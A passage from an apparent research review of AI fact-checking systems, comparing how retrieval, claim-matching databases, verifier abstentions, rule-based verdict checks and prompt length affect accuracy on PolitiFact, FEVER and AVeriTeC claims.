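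The database raised every model's score. The best standard models reached 0.90, and GPT-4o with both search and the database scored highest, at 0.92. GPT-4o mini scored lower with both than with the database alone (0.81 against 0.89), though its accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%.

DeVerna and colleagues report a mean gain of 233% from the database, but the scores themselves are a better guide to its benefit. Each gain is relative to the model's starting score, so the percentage is largest for models that started low. Llama 3.2 11B gained 336% with six summaries but only reached 0.64, while GPT-4o with search gained 21% and reached 0.92. The mean also counts each standard model three times, once for each number of summaries.

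### How bad the scores without evidence are

About 31% of the test claims are rated "false", so always answering "false" would be 31% accurate. Eight of the nine standard models did worse than that when given only the claim. But an answer must exactly match PolitiFact's fine-grained rating to count as correct, so answering "false" to a "pants on fire" claim is scored as just as wrong as answering "true". PolitiFact reserves "pants on fire" for false claims that are also ridiculous, which is a matter of taste as much as fact. Even GPT-4o with search and the database gave 36% of the "pants on fire" claims another rating, mostly "false".

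Models do better with fewer labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false. On PolitiFact's six-step scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% on "true" claims to 47% on "mostly true" ones.

The models are also old. They date from 2024 and early 2025, although DeVerna and colleagues published the final version in conference proceedings in July 2026. No one seems to have repeated the six-label test on models from 2026. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of corrections on social media, includes the closest equivalent as a side test. GPT-5.4 scored 2,159 PolitiFact claims for misleadingness, and the researchers chose a cut-off score to separate true or mostly true claims from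 false or mostly false ones. Macro-F1 was 0.725 for GPT-5.4 and 0.698 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

GPT-5.4 correctly classified 91% of the false claims but only 66% of the true ones. Because true claims were rare in the sample, these rates imply that it put about 312 claims in the true group, of which PolitiFact had rated about 180 false or mostly false. So a recent model still makes many mistakes on an easier version of the task. But Claude Opus 4.8 got most of its AVeriTeC claims right without evidence, so newer models may start from a higher score and gain less from a database.

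### What the search models cited

DeVerna and colleagues also recorded which pages the search models cited. Without the database, GPT-4o with search cited at least one page in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 63% and 44%. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking never did. The Gemini models therefore probably did poorly because they hardly used search, so their results are of little use for judging the effect of web evidence.

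The GPT models mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN, and the websites of the US Senate and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were also near the top. The researchers judged reliability using scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. Nearly 99% of the sources were "generally credible" on that scale, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

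The citations leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues measured this with a dataset that scores each website by who shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The most common score was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's, and the lean remained when they left PolitiFact out. The scores describe a site's audience, so they don't show whether the cited pages were slanted. The researchers leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search systems or a link between accuracy and political leaning among news sites, but they think it could reduce trust in a tool that fact-checks political claims. A database made only of PolitiFact articles would have the same problem, since PolitiFact's audience leans left.

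The GPT models in the PolitiFact test cited good sources, so the results don't support the idea that open search mainly returns bad ones. But the models often failed to cite the PolitiFact article that would have settled the claim, although PolitiFact had published one on every claim in the test. This is the test's strongest evidence for a database. Source quality may be worse with other chatbots and subjects. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) compared four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics.

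Finding the PolitiFact article doesn't fully explain the gain from search, though. GPT-4o with search had 77% accuracy. Even if it was right on every claim where it cited the article, it must have been right on at least 57% of the others, compared with 27% overall without search. Other fact-checks or news reports may have helped, or the model may have read the PolitiFact article without citing it.

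Sahitaj and colleagues reduced that possibility in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) by blocking fact-checking sites when they searched the web for 17,856 PolitiFact claims. They also discarded any result that mentioned "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk", then gave the models short extracts from the top ten remaining results. The extracts improved the performance of every Llama model they tested, and the larger models improved most. The models still had difficulty distinguishing neighbouring labels.

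### Looking up a verdict or reasoning to one

The main objection to the PolitiFact experiment is that the database contained the answers. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the right article was among the top six results for 98% of claims, usually ranked first. To score well, a model only had to recognise which summary was about the claim and copy its label. This is claim matching, finding an earlier fact-check of the same claim, and it requires much less than weighing evidence.

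The remaining errors fit this explanation. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision (the share of its labels that were right) of 0.97 and a recall (the share of claims with each label that it found) of 0.84, averaged over the six labels. So the labels it gave nearly always matched PolitiFact's, and most of its errors were abstentions. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored only 0.38 with the same summaries, so even copying seems to need a reasonably capable model.

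Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, tested what happens when the evidence doesn't include the verdict. They took 2,982 PolitiFact claims, about 600 for each of five labels after merging "false" with "pants on fire", and used the PolitiFact article on each claim as evidence. Three annotators spent about three months deleting sentences that gave away the verdict, such as "but this photo doesn't show it", and the commentary that connected the facts. The annotators cut 18% of the text overall, 25% in articles about false claims and 10% in articles about true ones.

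The table gives macro-F1 before and after the cuts. The last three rows come from an earlier version of the paper. HiSS splits a claim into parts and asks questions about each. RAV, Shukla and colleagues' own system, asks up to ten simple questions, answers them from the article and gives a verdict.

| System | Whole article | Verdict and commentary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, one prompt | 0.57 | 0.32 |
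| Llama 3.1 70B with HiSS | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with RAV | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one prompt | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one prompt | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Most systems lost a large part of their score, even though most of the facts were still there. Llama 3.1 70B fell close to the scores that DeVerna and colleagues measured when models were given only the claim, although the two tests use different claims, models and labels. RAV lost little, probably because the component that chooses its verdict receives only the questions and answers, not the article. This may also be why it did worse than the simple prompt on whole articles.

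The cuts may have removed sound reasoning along with text that gave away the verdict, since a fact-checker's commentary often explains why a fact matters. To test this, Shukla and colleagues had their annotators label 200 claims from the collection after the cuts. Fleiss' kappa between the three annotators and PolitiFact was 0.71, so people could usually still reach PolitiFact's verdict. But the annotators had made the cuts themselves and may have remembered some of the articles.

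DeVerna and colleagues argue more broadly that leading models can match good evidence to the correct label, and that they are limited by access to the right information. The experiment only weakly supports the first point, because the evidence contained the label. Shukla and colleagues' results are evidence against it, at least for models of that generation. The point about access is better supported. When a fact-check of the claim exists, giving it to the model works far better than relying on the model to find it, which is useful to know even if the task is only a lookup.

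### Claims that nobody has checked

A database of fact-checks only helps with claims that someone has already checked. PolitiFact published about four fact-checks a day over the period that DeVerna and colleagues covered. Every claim in their test was in the database by design, so the test doesn't measure how often a real system would find a match.

Putta and colleagues designed an early version of ClaimCheck, from May 2025, to look for an existing fact-check first. It searched Google for the claim and kept only articles that were older than the claim and came from 17 outlets, including PolitiFact, Snopes, AFP and Africa Check. A 7-billion-parameter model then read the articles in turn until it found a relevant one. If it found none, the system wrote its own questions, searched the web for each and answered them from the top five pages.

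On the 500 AVeriTeC development claims, the system found a relevant fact-check for 79 (15.8%) and got 60 of those right. The matching step raised overall accuracy from 59.8% to 62.6%, a gain of 2.8 points, or 14 claims. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.1 points, which doesn't agree with its results.) If matching changed nothing on the other claims, it raised the number correct among the 79 from about 46 to 60, a considerable gain on a small share of the claims.

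AVeriTeC probably understates how often matching would work in everyday use. A fact-checker considered each of its claims worth a new article, so it likely contains few repeats of old rumours. PolitiFact's archive overstates how often matching would work. The true share depends on how often people repeat old claims, which neither test measures.

Matching is also harder outside a test, because people online word claims in their own way and often post them as images. DeVerna and colleagues searched their database with PolitiFact's wording of each claim. *o-MEGA* (2025), a study of how to explain such matches, gives the example of a screenshot of a tweet that mentions 80,000 pages of Pfizer data, harm to pregnant women and a vaccine with "a 12% efficacy rate". The matching database entry is a single sentence saying that newly released documents show the vaccine to be "12% effective". A system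 has to extract the text from the image and identify the one claim that matches.

A wrong match can be worse than none, because the system then applies a professional verdict to the wrong claim. Putta and colleagues saw this when an article checked several claims and the model used the verdict on a different one. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Its Database of Known Fakes compares only the first 100 characters of a text with its stored claims, which imitates a headline and avoids loose matches. The tool shows any match above a set score with a link to the original article, so the user can check that it covers the same claim. A separate component compares longer passages.

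When the database has no match for a claim, a system should either abstain or search elsewhere. The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing and abstained when it was there. The summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, but these are the cases most like a new claim. The models abstained nearly twice as often on "pants on fire" claims, for which the database search also failed more often, so they may have partly detected when the summary was missing. DeVerna and colleagues warn that results on breaking news could be worse, and the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found multiple errors when it asked chatbots about claims just before it published its own checks.

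Other changes improved ClaimCheck much more than matching did. With the same evidence, it scored 39.6% with GPT-4o as the final verifier and 28.0% with the original 7-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model on AVeriTeC verdicts raised its score to 62.6%. Without this training, both models tended to answer "not enough information" even when they had enough. The version that Putta and colleagues released in October 2025 reached 76.4% without a separate matching step. On a sample of 100 claims, it scored 75% with the model's reasoning mode on and 54% with it off.

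Reasoning added 21 points when ClaimCheck had web pages to work with, and it helped most when the model summarised the pages and when it chose the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues found a much smaller effect, probably because their comparison gave the models no evidence to reason about.

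## The case that many errors come after the evidence is found

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran it through their system, the search returned the sentence the annotators had chosen, which describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The verifier marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that checks verdicts found no passage marked as supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information", when the correct verdict was "refuted".

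This claim would count as a success in a recall score and a failure in an accuracy score, but neither score would show that the error arose after the search, or that the system's own safeguard replaced one wrong label with another. Better search can't fix this kind of error. Usmanova and colleagues found that gold evidence adds 14 to 22 points, but such errors can still be common, because a verifier can gain 20 points from gold evidence and still get a third of its claims wrong.

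### Tracing the evidence from store to verdict

To find out how common these errors are, Pavlíček and colleagues used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a later collection of claims that people wrote to be hard for fact-checking systems. The verifier was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, a small open model that runs on a local machine.

The same model checked the same claims against small evidence stores and against full collections. The small stores contained only the annotators' evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a separate set of one to ten question-and-answer units for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections were all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million two-sentence passages, and the AVeriTeC web archive, split into 55 million passages.

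The basic system searches once. It ranks passages by BM25 and by closeness in meaning, then scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + its rank) from each list, so passages near the top of both lists score highest. Another model reorders the top 40, and the verifier reads at most eight passages, or 16,000 characters.

Pavlíček and colleagues saved every passage with its source, so they could check whether the annotators' evidence was in the store, among the 40 candidates and in the verifier's prompt. A FEVER claim can have several alternative sets of gold sentences, and its evidence counts as complete if one whole set is in the place being checked. For AVeriTeC claims with the small stores, every question-and-answer unit must be present. Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" have no gold evidence, which leaves 228 claims to trace.

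With the small stores, one search gave the verifier complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims. The stores were too small for this to be much of a test of search quality, but it makes the remaining errors easier to interpret. The system was right on 81.0% of FEVER claims, 74.2% of FEVER 2.0 claims and 65.0% of AVeriTeC claims, and got 78 claims wrong in total. Sixteen of these were Wikipedia claims without gold evidence. Of the other 62 errors, two came from dropping part of the evidence before it reached the verifier, and four came from replies that the system could not process. In the remaining 56, the verifier had the complete evidence and the final verdict was still wrong.

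In 33 of those 56 errors, the system answered "not enough information" for claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. Of these 33 claims, 22 were from AVeriTeC. The system gave that answer for 30 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, and it was correct for six of them.

### Abstentions by the verifier itself

In 15 of the 33 cases, the verifier abstained. One claim calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film, and the evidence describes it as science fiction. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the verifier did not. It also did not rule out a music genre called benzodiazepine when the evidence defined benzodiazepines as a class of drugs. On two other claims, it did not accept that "started living" meant "was born".

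The AVeriTeC abstentions were of two kinds. On four claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated-news site, and the verifier answered that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. Another four claims needed a step that the verifier didn't take, such as dividing one count by another to check a percentage.

Some of these are clearly failures, but others depend on how much a fact-checker should infer. A film can be both science fiction and horror, just as Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian in FEVER's own example, so the verifier's abstention on the film claim is arguably closer to FEVER's standard than the official label is. The satire cases are harder to defend, because knowing that a joke site invented a story gives readers most of what they need to decide whether to believe it.

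Pavlíček and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the abstentions into these groups, and no human independently checked the sorting. The verifier's number of abstentions doesn't depend on the sorting, because the researchers took it from the saved replies.

### Rules that overturn verdicts

The other 18 abstentions came from the program that checks verdicts. It applies four rules after the verifier has answered, and changes any verdict that breaks a rule to "not enough information". The table shows the effect of these rules across all 293 claims with the small stores. A change was harmful if it removed a correct verdict, beneficial if it turned a wrong verdict into a correct abstention, and neutral if it turned a wrong verdict into a wrong abstention.

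| Rule | Verdicts changed | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier must have marked at least one passage the same way as its verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| For "supported", the verifier must report that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Conflicting evidence" requires passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
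| If the claim reports what someone said, a second call to the model must confirm who said it, what they said and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules lowered the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65, raised it on FEVER from 80 to 81, and left it at 69 on FEVER 2.0.

The rule about reported speech, which looks for words such as "said" and "declared", caused most of the damage. It applied to a claim about when Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared", and blocked a correct refutation based on a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date. It also applied to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", about Nigeria, because the program mistook "states" for a verb. Pavlíček and colleagues accept that these are defects to repair and do not argue against checking verdicts in general. In the accuracy score, the defects looked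 like a verifier that abstains too often. The researchers found them by recording the verdict before and after applying the rules.

The Labor Day error occurred in five of the 18 cases. Each time, the verifier's reasoning and its marks on the passages pointed to "refuted", but the verifier entered "supported" in the verdict field. The rule detected the contradiction but could only abstain. If the program had taken the verdict from the marks instead, all five would have been correct.

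The count of harmful and beneficial changes may slightly understate the value of the rules. Fourteen of the 24 verdicts they overturned were wrong, and for someone deciding whether to share a story, a wrong "supported" is worse than an unnecessary "not enough information", though accuracy counts the two errors equally.

### Other verifiers with the same evidence

A 9-billion-parameter model is small, so Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten open models the same passages from the annotators' evidence for each of the 293 claims. The table gives accuracy in percent, the number of abstentions on the 215 claims that the annotators labelled supported or refuted, and the net change in correct verdicts due to the rules.

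| Verifier | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Abstentions (of 215) | Net effect of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83.0 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 37 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.0 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 28 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 50 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 44 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 82 | 0 |
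| Phi-4 14B | 80.0 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 60 | +3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0 | 78.5 | 60.0 | 43 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 75 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0 | 73.1 | 48.0 | 40 | −5 |

Every model abstained on some claims that the annotators had decided, and the smallest model did so least often. The ten models made 476 such abstentions, and 391 of them came from the verifier itself. Many fell on the same claims, with at least seven models abstaining on 26 claims and none abstaining on 76. The rules removed 57 correct verdicts and added 22, even without the rule about reported speech, which did not yet exist. Their effect varied with how each model filled in its reply. Muse Glimmer often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, and the coverage rule overturned 15 of its verdicts.

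The Labor Day contradiction appeared in eight of the ten models, including the largest. In 27 of the overturned verdicts, the verifier chose one label while every passage it had marked with confidence pointed to the other. The marks matched the annotators' label in 19 of those cases.

Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the gold evidence in these prompts was complete. It should have been complete in most cases, because the passages came from the annotators' evidence, but the test can't show whether it was for any particular abstention.

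*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test by the same group, without any search. It used 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 had conflicting evidence and 45 had not enough evidence. Each prompt contained the annotators' answers, mixed with answers written for other claims on related topics. Qwen 3.5 9B gave the right verdict on 186 claims and Qwen 3.5 27B on 156. The larger model abstained on 151 claims and the smaller one on 93. When the larger model did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

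One claim in this test is that two named men threw bacon at a mosque and were sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence describes the attack and the sentence but calls the men "the pair". The 9B model answered "supported" and noted the missing names as a minor gap, while the 27B model abstained. The prompt requires evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model followed its instructions more literally than the annotators had followed theirs. The researchers wrote the prompt while working with the 9B model and tried no other prompt, which may have favoured that model. Claude Opus 4.8's low score with poor passages may have the same cause.

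A strict verifier helps when the evidence is missing. In a second version of the test, the prompt contained only answers written for other claims. The 9B model still gave a supported or refuted verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model did so on 21. Neither model was much better at telling whether the evidence was present or missing, but the larger one abstained more in both cases.

Strictness doesn't always increase with size. In question answering, *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. Models also gave some wrong answers even when the text contained enough information to answer correctly.

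Claims with conflicting evidence were the hardest. The 9B model was right on seven of the 45 such claims and the 27B model on one. The prompt always included the annotators' answers, which already covered both sides of the evidence, so a better search would have added nothing.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried using more computation on each claim. They ran the 9B model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict, which raised its score from 186 to 196. They also built a "Tribunal", in which two calls to a model propose quotations for or against the claim, and a third call judges each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support. A program then works out the verdict. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal abstained on 132 claims and got 164 right. Using the single verifier's verdict when the Tribunal abstained gave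 a score of 195, about the same as the majority vote.

Some of the Tribunal's abstentions again came from a rule. One claim says that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but three annotators' answers put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single verifiers refuted the claim. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained, because a rule rejects numerical comparisons unless the claim itself states the period.

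These verifiers are all open models. A stronger verifier may make fewer of these errors, as Claude Opus 4.8's high score with gold evidence suggests. But Claude's test did not include the enlarged set of hard cases used to test the 27B model, and Claude could already answer most of its test cases correctly without the evidence.

### The same claims against the full collections

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with the full collections, the accuracy of the single search fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC. These losses are as large as those that support the retrieval view, but the affected claims differ between the two kinds of collection.

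With Wikipedia, the loss is almost entirely on claims labelled "not enough information". On claims with gold evidence, the system got 56 of 66 right on FEVER, compared with 57 with the small store, and 45 of 62 right on FEVER 2.0, compared with 44. On claims without gold evidence, it got 6 of 34 right on FEVER, compared with 24 with the small store, and 8 of 31 right on FEVER 2.0, compared with 25. In nearly all of these errors, it answered "supported" or "refuted".

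For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store contained nothing about the claim's subject, so abstaining was easy. Wikipedia does have pages on those subjects, which gave the verifier something to base a verdict on. The new verdicts may not all be wrong, because Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified them. FEVER's annotators missed some usable sentences, so Wikipedia may contain answers to a few of the claims. That is unlikely to explain most of a loss this large.

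Most of the loss on AVeriTeC is on claims with a definite answer. The system got 20 of the 66 refuted claims right instead of 42, and 14 of the 21 supported claims instead of 17. The search found much less here. Only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page had all the cited pages in their archive, and the search returned a passage from every cited page for six claims.

The table shows where the trace of the annotators' evidence broke off for the errors on claims that have such evidence.

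| What happened to the annotators' evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but not among the 40 candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Among the candidates, but dropped before the verifier | 2 | 3 |
| System returned no valid answer | 4 | 2 |
| Complete, and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| All | 62 | 90 |

The last column is good evidence for the retrieval view. In the harder and more realistic condition, the annotators' evidence was incomplete for 68 of the 90 errors. That is the strongest reason to doubt that Pavlíček and colleagues' findings with the small stores hold for a system in use. But a missing cited page doesn't prove that the search caused the error, since the system was right on 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims with a cited page missing from the archive.

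The AVeriTeC comparison also changes the type of evidence along with the size of the store. The small stores hold annotators' answers, which can restate the fact-checker's conclusion, while the full archive holds raw text from web pages. On the 39 claims whose archive held every cited page, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 with the small stores to 13 with the full archive. The search found all the cited pages for only six of those claims, so it may still account for most of the loss. Some of the loss may come from the verifier's difficulty with messier text, and the test can't separate the two causes. The count of complete evidence is also uncertain, because the search can find a passage from a cited page without finding the right one.

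Part of the AVeriTeC loss came after retrieval. With the full archive, the rules removed 14 correct verdicts and produced one correct abstention. Without the rules, the system would have been right on 49 claims instead of 36. Accuracy would have fallen 22 points between the small stores and the full archive, from 71% to 49%, instead of 29 points.

### Longer searches

A natural response to missing evidence is to search again. Pavlíček and colleagues built four methods that do this and compared them with the single search:

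- The gate shows the model what the search found and asks whether it is enough. If it isn't, the model names the missing fact and the system searches for it, up to three searches in all.
- The question ledger has the model write up to three questions before any search, then search for each one and follow up on those still open.
- The dependency controller uses the answer to one question in the next. To check where the founder of a company was born, it first has to find a source that names the founder, and the program checks the quotation before it continues.
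- The tool agent decides for itself when to search, read, reorder or stop, with at most six searches per claim.

The table gives accuracy in percent with the full collections and the average number of language model calls per claim. It omits the dependency controller, which the researchers did not run again because, with the small stores, it scored 14 to 23 points below the single search and often failed to finish.

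| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

None of the methods recovered more than a small part of the 17 to 29 points lost. The question ledger changed the passages for about four claims in five, but it corrected roughly as many verdicts as it made wrong. The tool agent did best on AVeriTeC, where it gained 6 points, with an uncertainty range of −3 to +15. Its gain doesn't seem to come from finding more of the annotators' evidence. It passed complete evidence to the verifier for 43 FEVER claims and 42 FEVER 2.0 claims, while the single search did so for 54 and 55. The agent had found more of the evidence than it passed on, so it was dropping good passages when it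 chose what the verifier would read.

Differences this small are hard to interpret because, as with the small stores, identical requests sometimes got different verdicts. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search twice on the full collections, 292 of the 293 requests to the verifier were identical, yet 32 verdicts changed and accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. They suspected that the server was reusing parts of earlier requests but did not establish this. In a later run that kept one copy of the model loaded throughout, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one wrong, the ledger corrected 21 and made 19 wrong, and the agent corrected 34 and made 24 wrong. Searching longer may therefore help, but only by a few points.

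Another weakness is that the researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system. They had also written earlier rules after reading its errors on the FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC claims, though they switched those rules off for this test. To check the Wikipedia results, they ran the single search and the tool agent on 714 new claims. The single search scored 55.7%, and the agent, which made nearly nine calls per claim, scored 54.2%. The single search's scores on FEVER and FEVER 2.0 were 63.4% and 52.4%, close to the originals, so reusing claims doesn't seem to have raised the earlier Wikipedia scores much. There is no such check for the agent's gain on AVeriTeC.

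### Long prompts and the position of the evidence

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, tests whether a verifier does better with the whole manuscript than with retrieved passages. The whole manuscript added only a point or two on most of its sets of claims, and the researchers conclude that reasoning limits performance on those sets. On another set, whose claims come from known passages, the model o4-mini gained 8.4 points when it got the exact passage instead of search results, so search limited performance there.

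Giving a verifier the whole manuscript isn't quite the same as perfect retrieval, though, because it can overlook a passage in a long text. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*. They used 907 climate claims from ClimateFEVER, 4,000 claims from HOVER that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 4,000 from FEVEROUS, which is also based on Wikipedia. Five open models chose between "supports" and "refutes" for each claim. The table gives their accuracy in percent with the claim alone and with the claim plus only the gold evidence.

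| Model | HOVER, claim only | HOVER, gold | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, gold | ClimateFEVER, claim only | ClimateFEVER, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 61 | 62 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53 | 63 | 62 | 82 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 61 | 63 | 61 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64 | 65 | 64 | 82 | 82 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 63 | 62 | 82 | 83 | 84 |

The HOVER results support the view that reasoning is often the limit. With the gold evidence in a short prompt and only two possible answers, no model got more than 65% of the claims right, while random guessing would get about half. Gold evidence helped much more on FEVEROUS, where it added 14 to 20 points.

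Bernardelle and colleagues then hid the same evidence in filler text from the Wikipedia article on llamas (the animals). They made prompts of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and put the evidence at eleven evenly spaced depths from beginning to end. Accuracy generally fell as prompts got longer, though the two Qwen 3 models did worst at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192. Accuracy was usually highest when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the prompt.

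For some models the effect was large. On FEVEROUS, Qwen 2.5 7B had 82% accuracy with the evidence alone. In longer prompts, its accuracy at the worst length was 69% with the evidence at the start and 67% with the evidence at the end. With the evidence in the middle of a 16,384-token prompt, its accuracy was 52%, ten points lower than without any evidence. Llama 3.1 70B fell further on ClimateFEVER, from 83% with the claim alone to 44% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through an 8,192-token prompt. Qwen 3 32B was the most stable model, and its accuracy on FEVEROUS never fell below 70%.

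Text about llamas is unlike most irrelevant search results, which are usually about the same subject as the claim. A model might more easily mistake those results for evidence, so this test could understate the problem. It could also overstate it, because few systems send the verifier 16,000 tokens of almost entirely useless text. Pavlíček and colleagues' limit of 16,000 characters is roughly 4,000 tokens. The models in the test also had no way to abstain, which would have been reasonable when most of the prompt was irrelevant.

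The order of passages matters in short prompts too. In the test with 300 claims and no search, the 9B model read each claim five times with only the order of the passages changed, and it gave the same answer all five times on only 200 claims.

Stronger models seem to be much less sensitive to the position of evidence in the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models questions with 20 documents, one of which held the answer, and tested that document in five positions. In English, the difference between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Arabic was harder for some of the large models, with a difference of 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4. On multiple-choice questions, asking a model to reason step by step usually reduced its preference for particular positions.

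*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a prompt contains both correct evidence and evidence that contradicts it. Some small models, such as Qwen 3 8B, did notably better when the correct evidence came first, while the order generally affected reasoning models less. Both studies tested question answering, so they don't show how often the order of passages would change a strong model's verdict on a claim.

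## The case that gold evidence is a misleading yardstick

A third view is that the gold score depends too much on how people built the evidence and the test to be a fair measure of what a verifier can do with good evidence. Researchers who blame the search and researchers who blame the verifier both treat it as a fair measure. Annotators usually assemble gold evidence after a professional has reached a verdict, which tends to raise the gold score. Searches turn up published fact-checks and models retain old verdicts from training, which tends to raise the score with retrieved evidence. If both scores are distorted in these ways, the gap between them doesn't directly measure the accuracy a system would lose in real use.

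### Evidence that nobody had published yet

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how professionals refute false claims and whether software could do the same. They read 100 fact-checks from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that depended on images, scam pages or impostor messages. The fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted the claim, such as official statistics, in only 20 of the other 75 (27%). In 49, they had to establish where the claim came from and then show that the source was satire, or that it didn't support the claim. In five, they reported only that no trustworthy evidence supported the claim.

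Their main example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody had published a page saying that vaccine makers would not kill sharks, so a search for counter-evidence would have found nothing. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. The web contained counter-evidence only after they published their article.

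An annotator who turns that article into questions will ask whether the vaccines contain squalene, because the article has established that this is what matters, while a retriever starts with only the claim. Part of the evidence gap therefore comes from the annotator knowing what to ask, and better ranking of search results won't remove that part. Newer systems aren't limited to the 27%, though. Glockner and colleagues were describing systems that match a claim's content to a page's content, whereas a model with a search tool can at least try to find the claim's origin.

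Gold evidence can also be newer than the claim it is used to check. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, found reliable publication dates for the pages behind 2,232 of AVeriTeC's 5,565 gold answers on supported and refuted claims. Of those 2,232 answers, 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. The annotators' search bar had a date limit, but they could also follow links in the fact-checking article, which is probably where many of the later pages came from.

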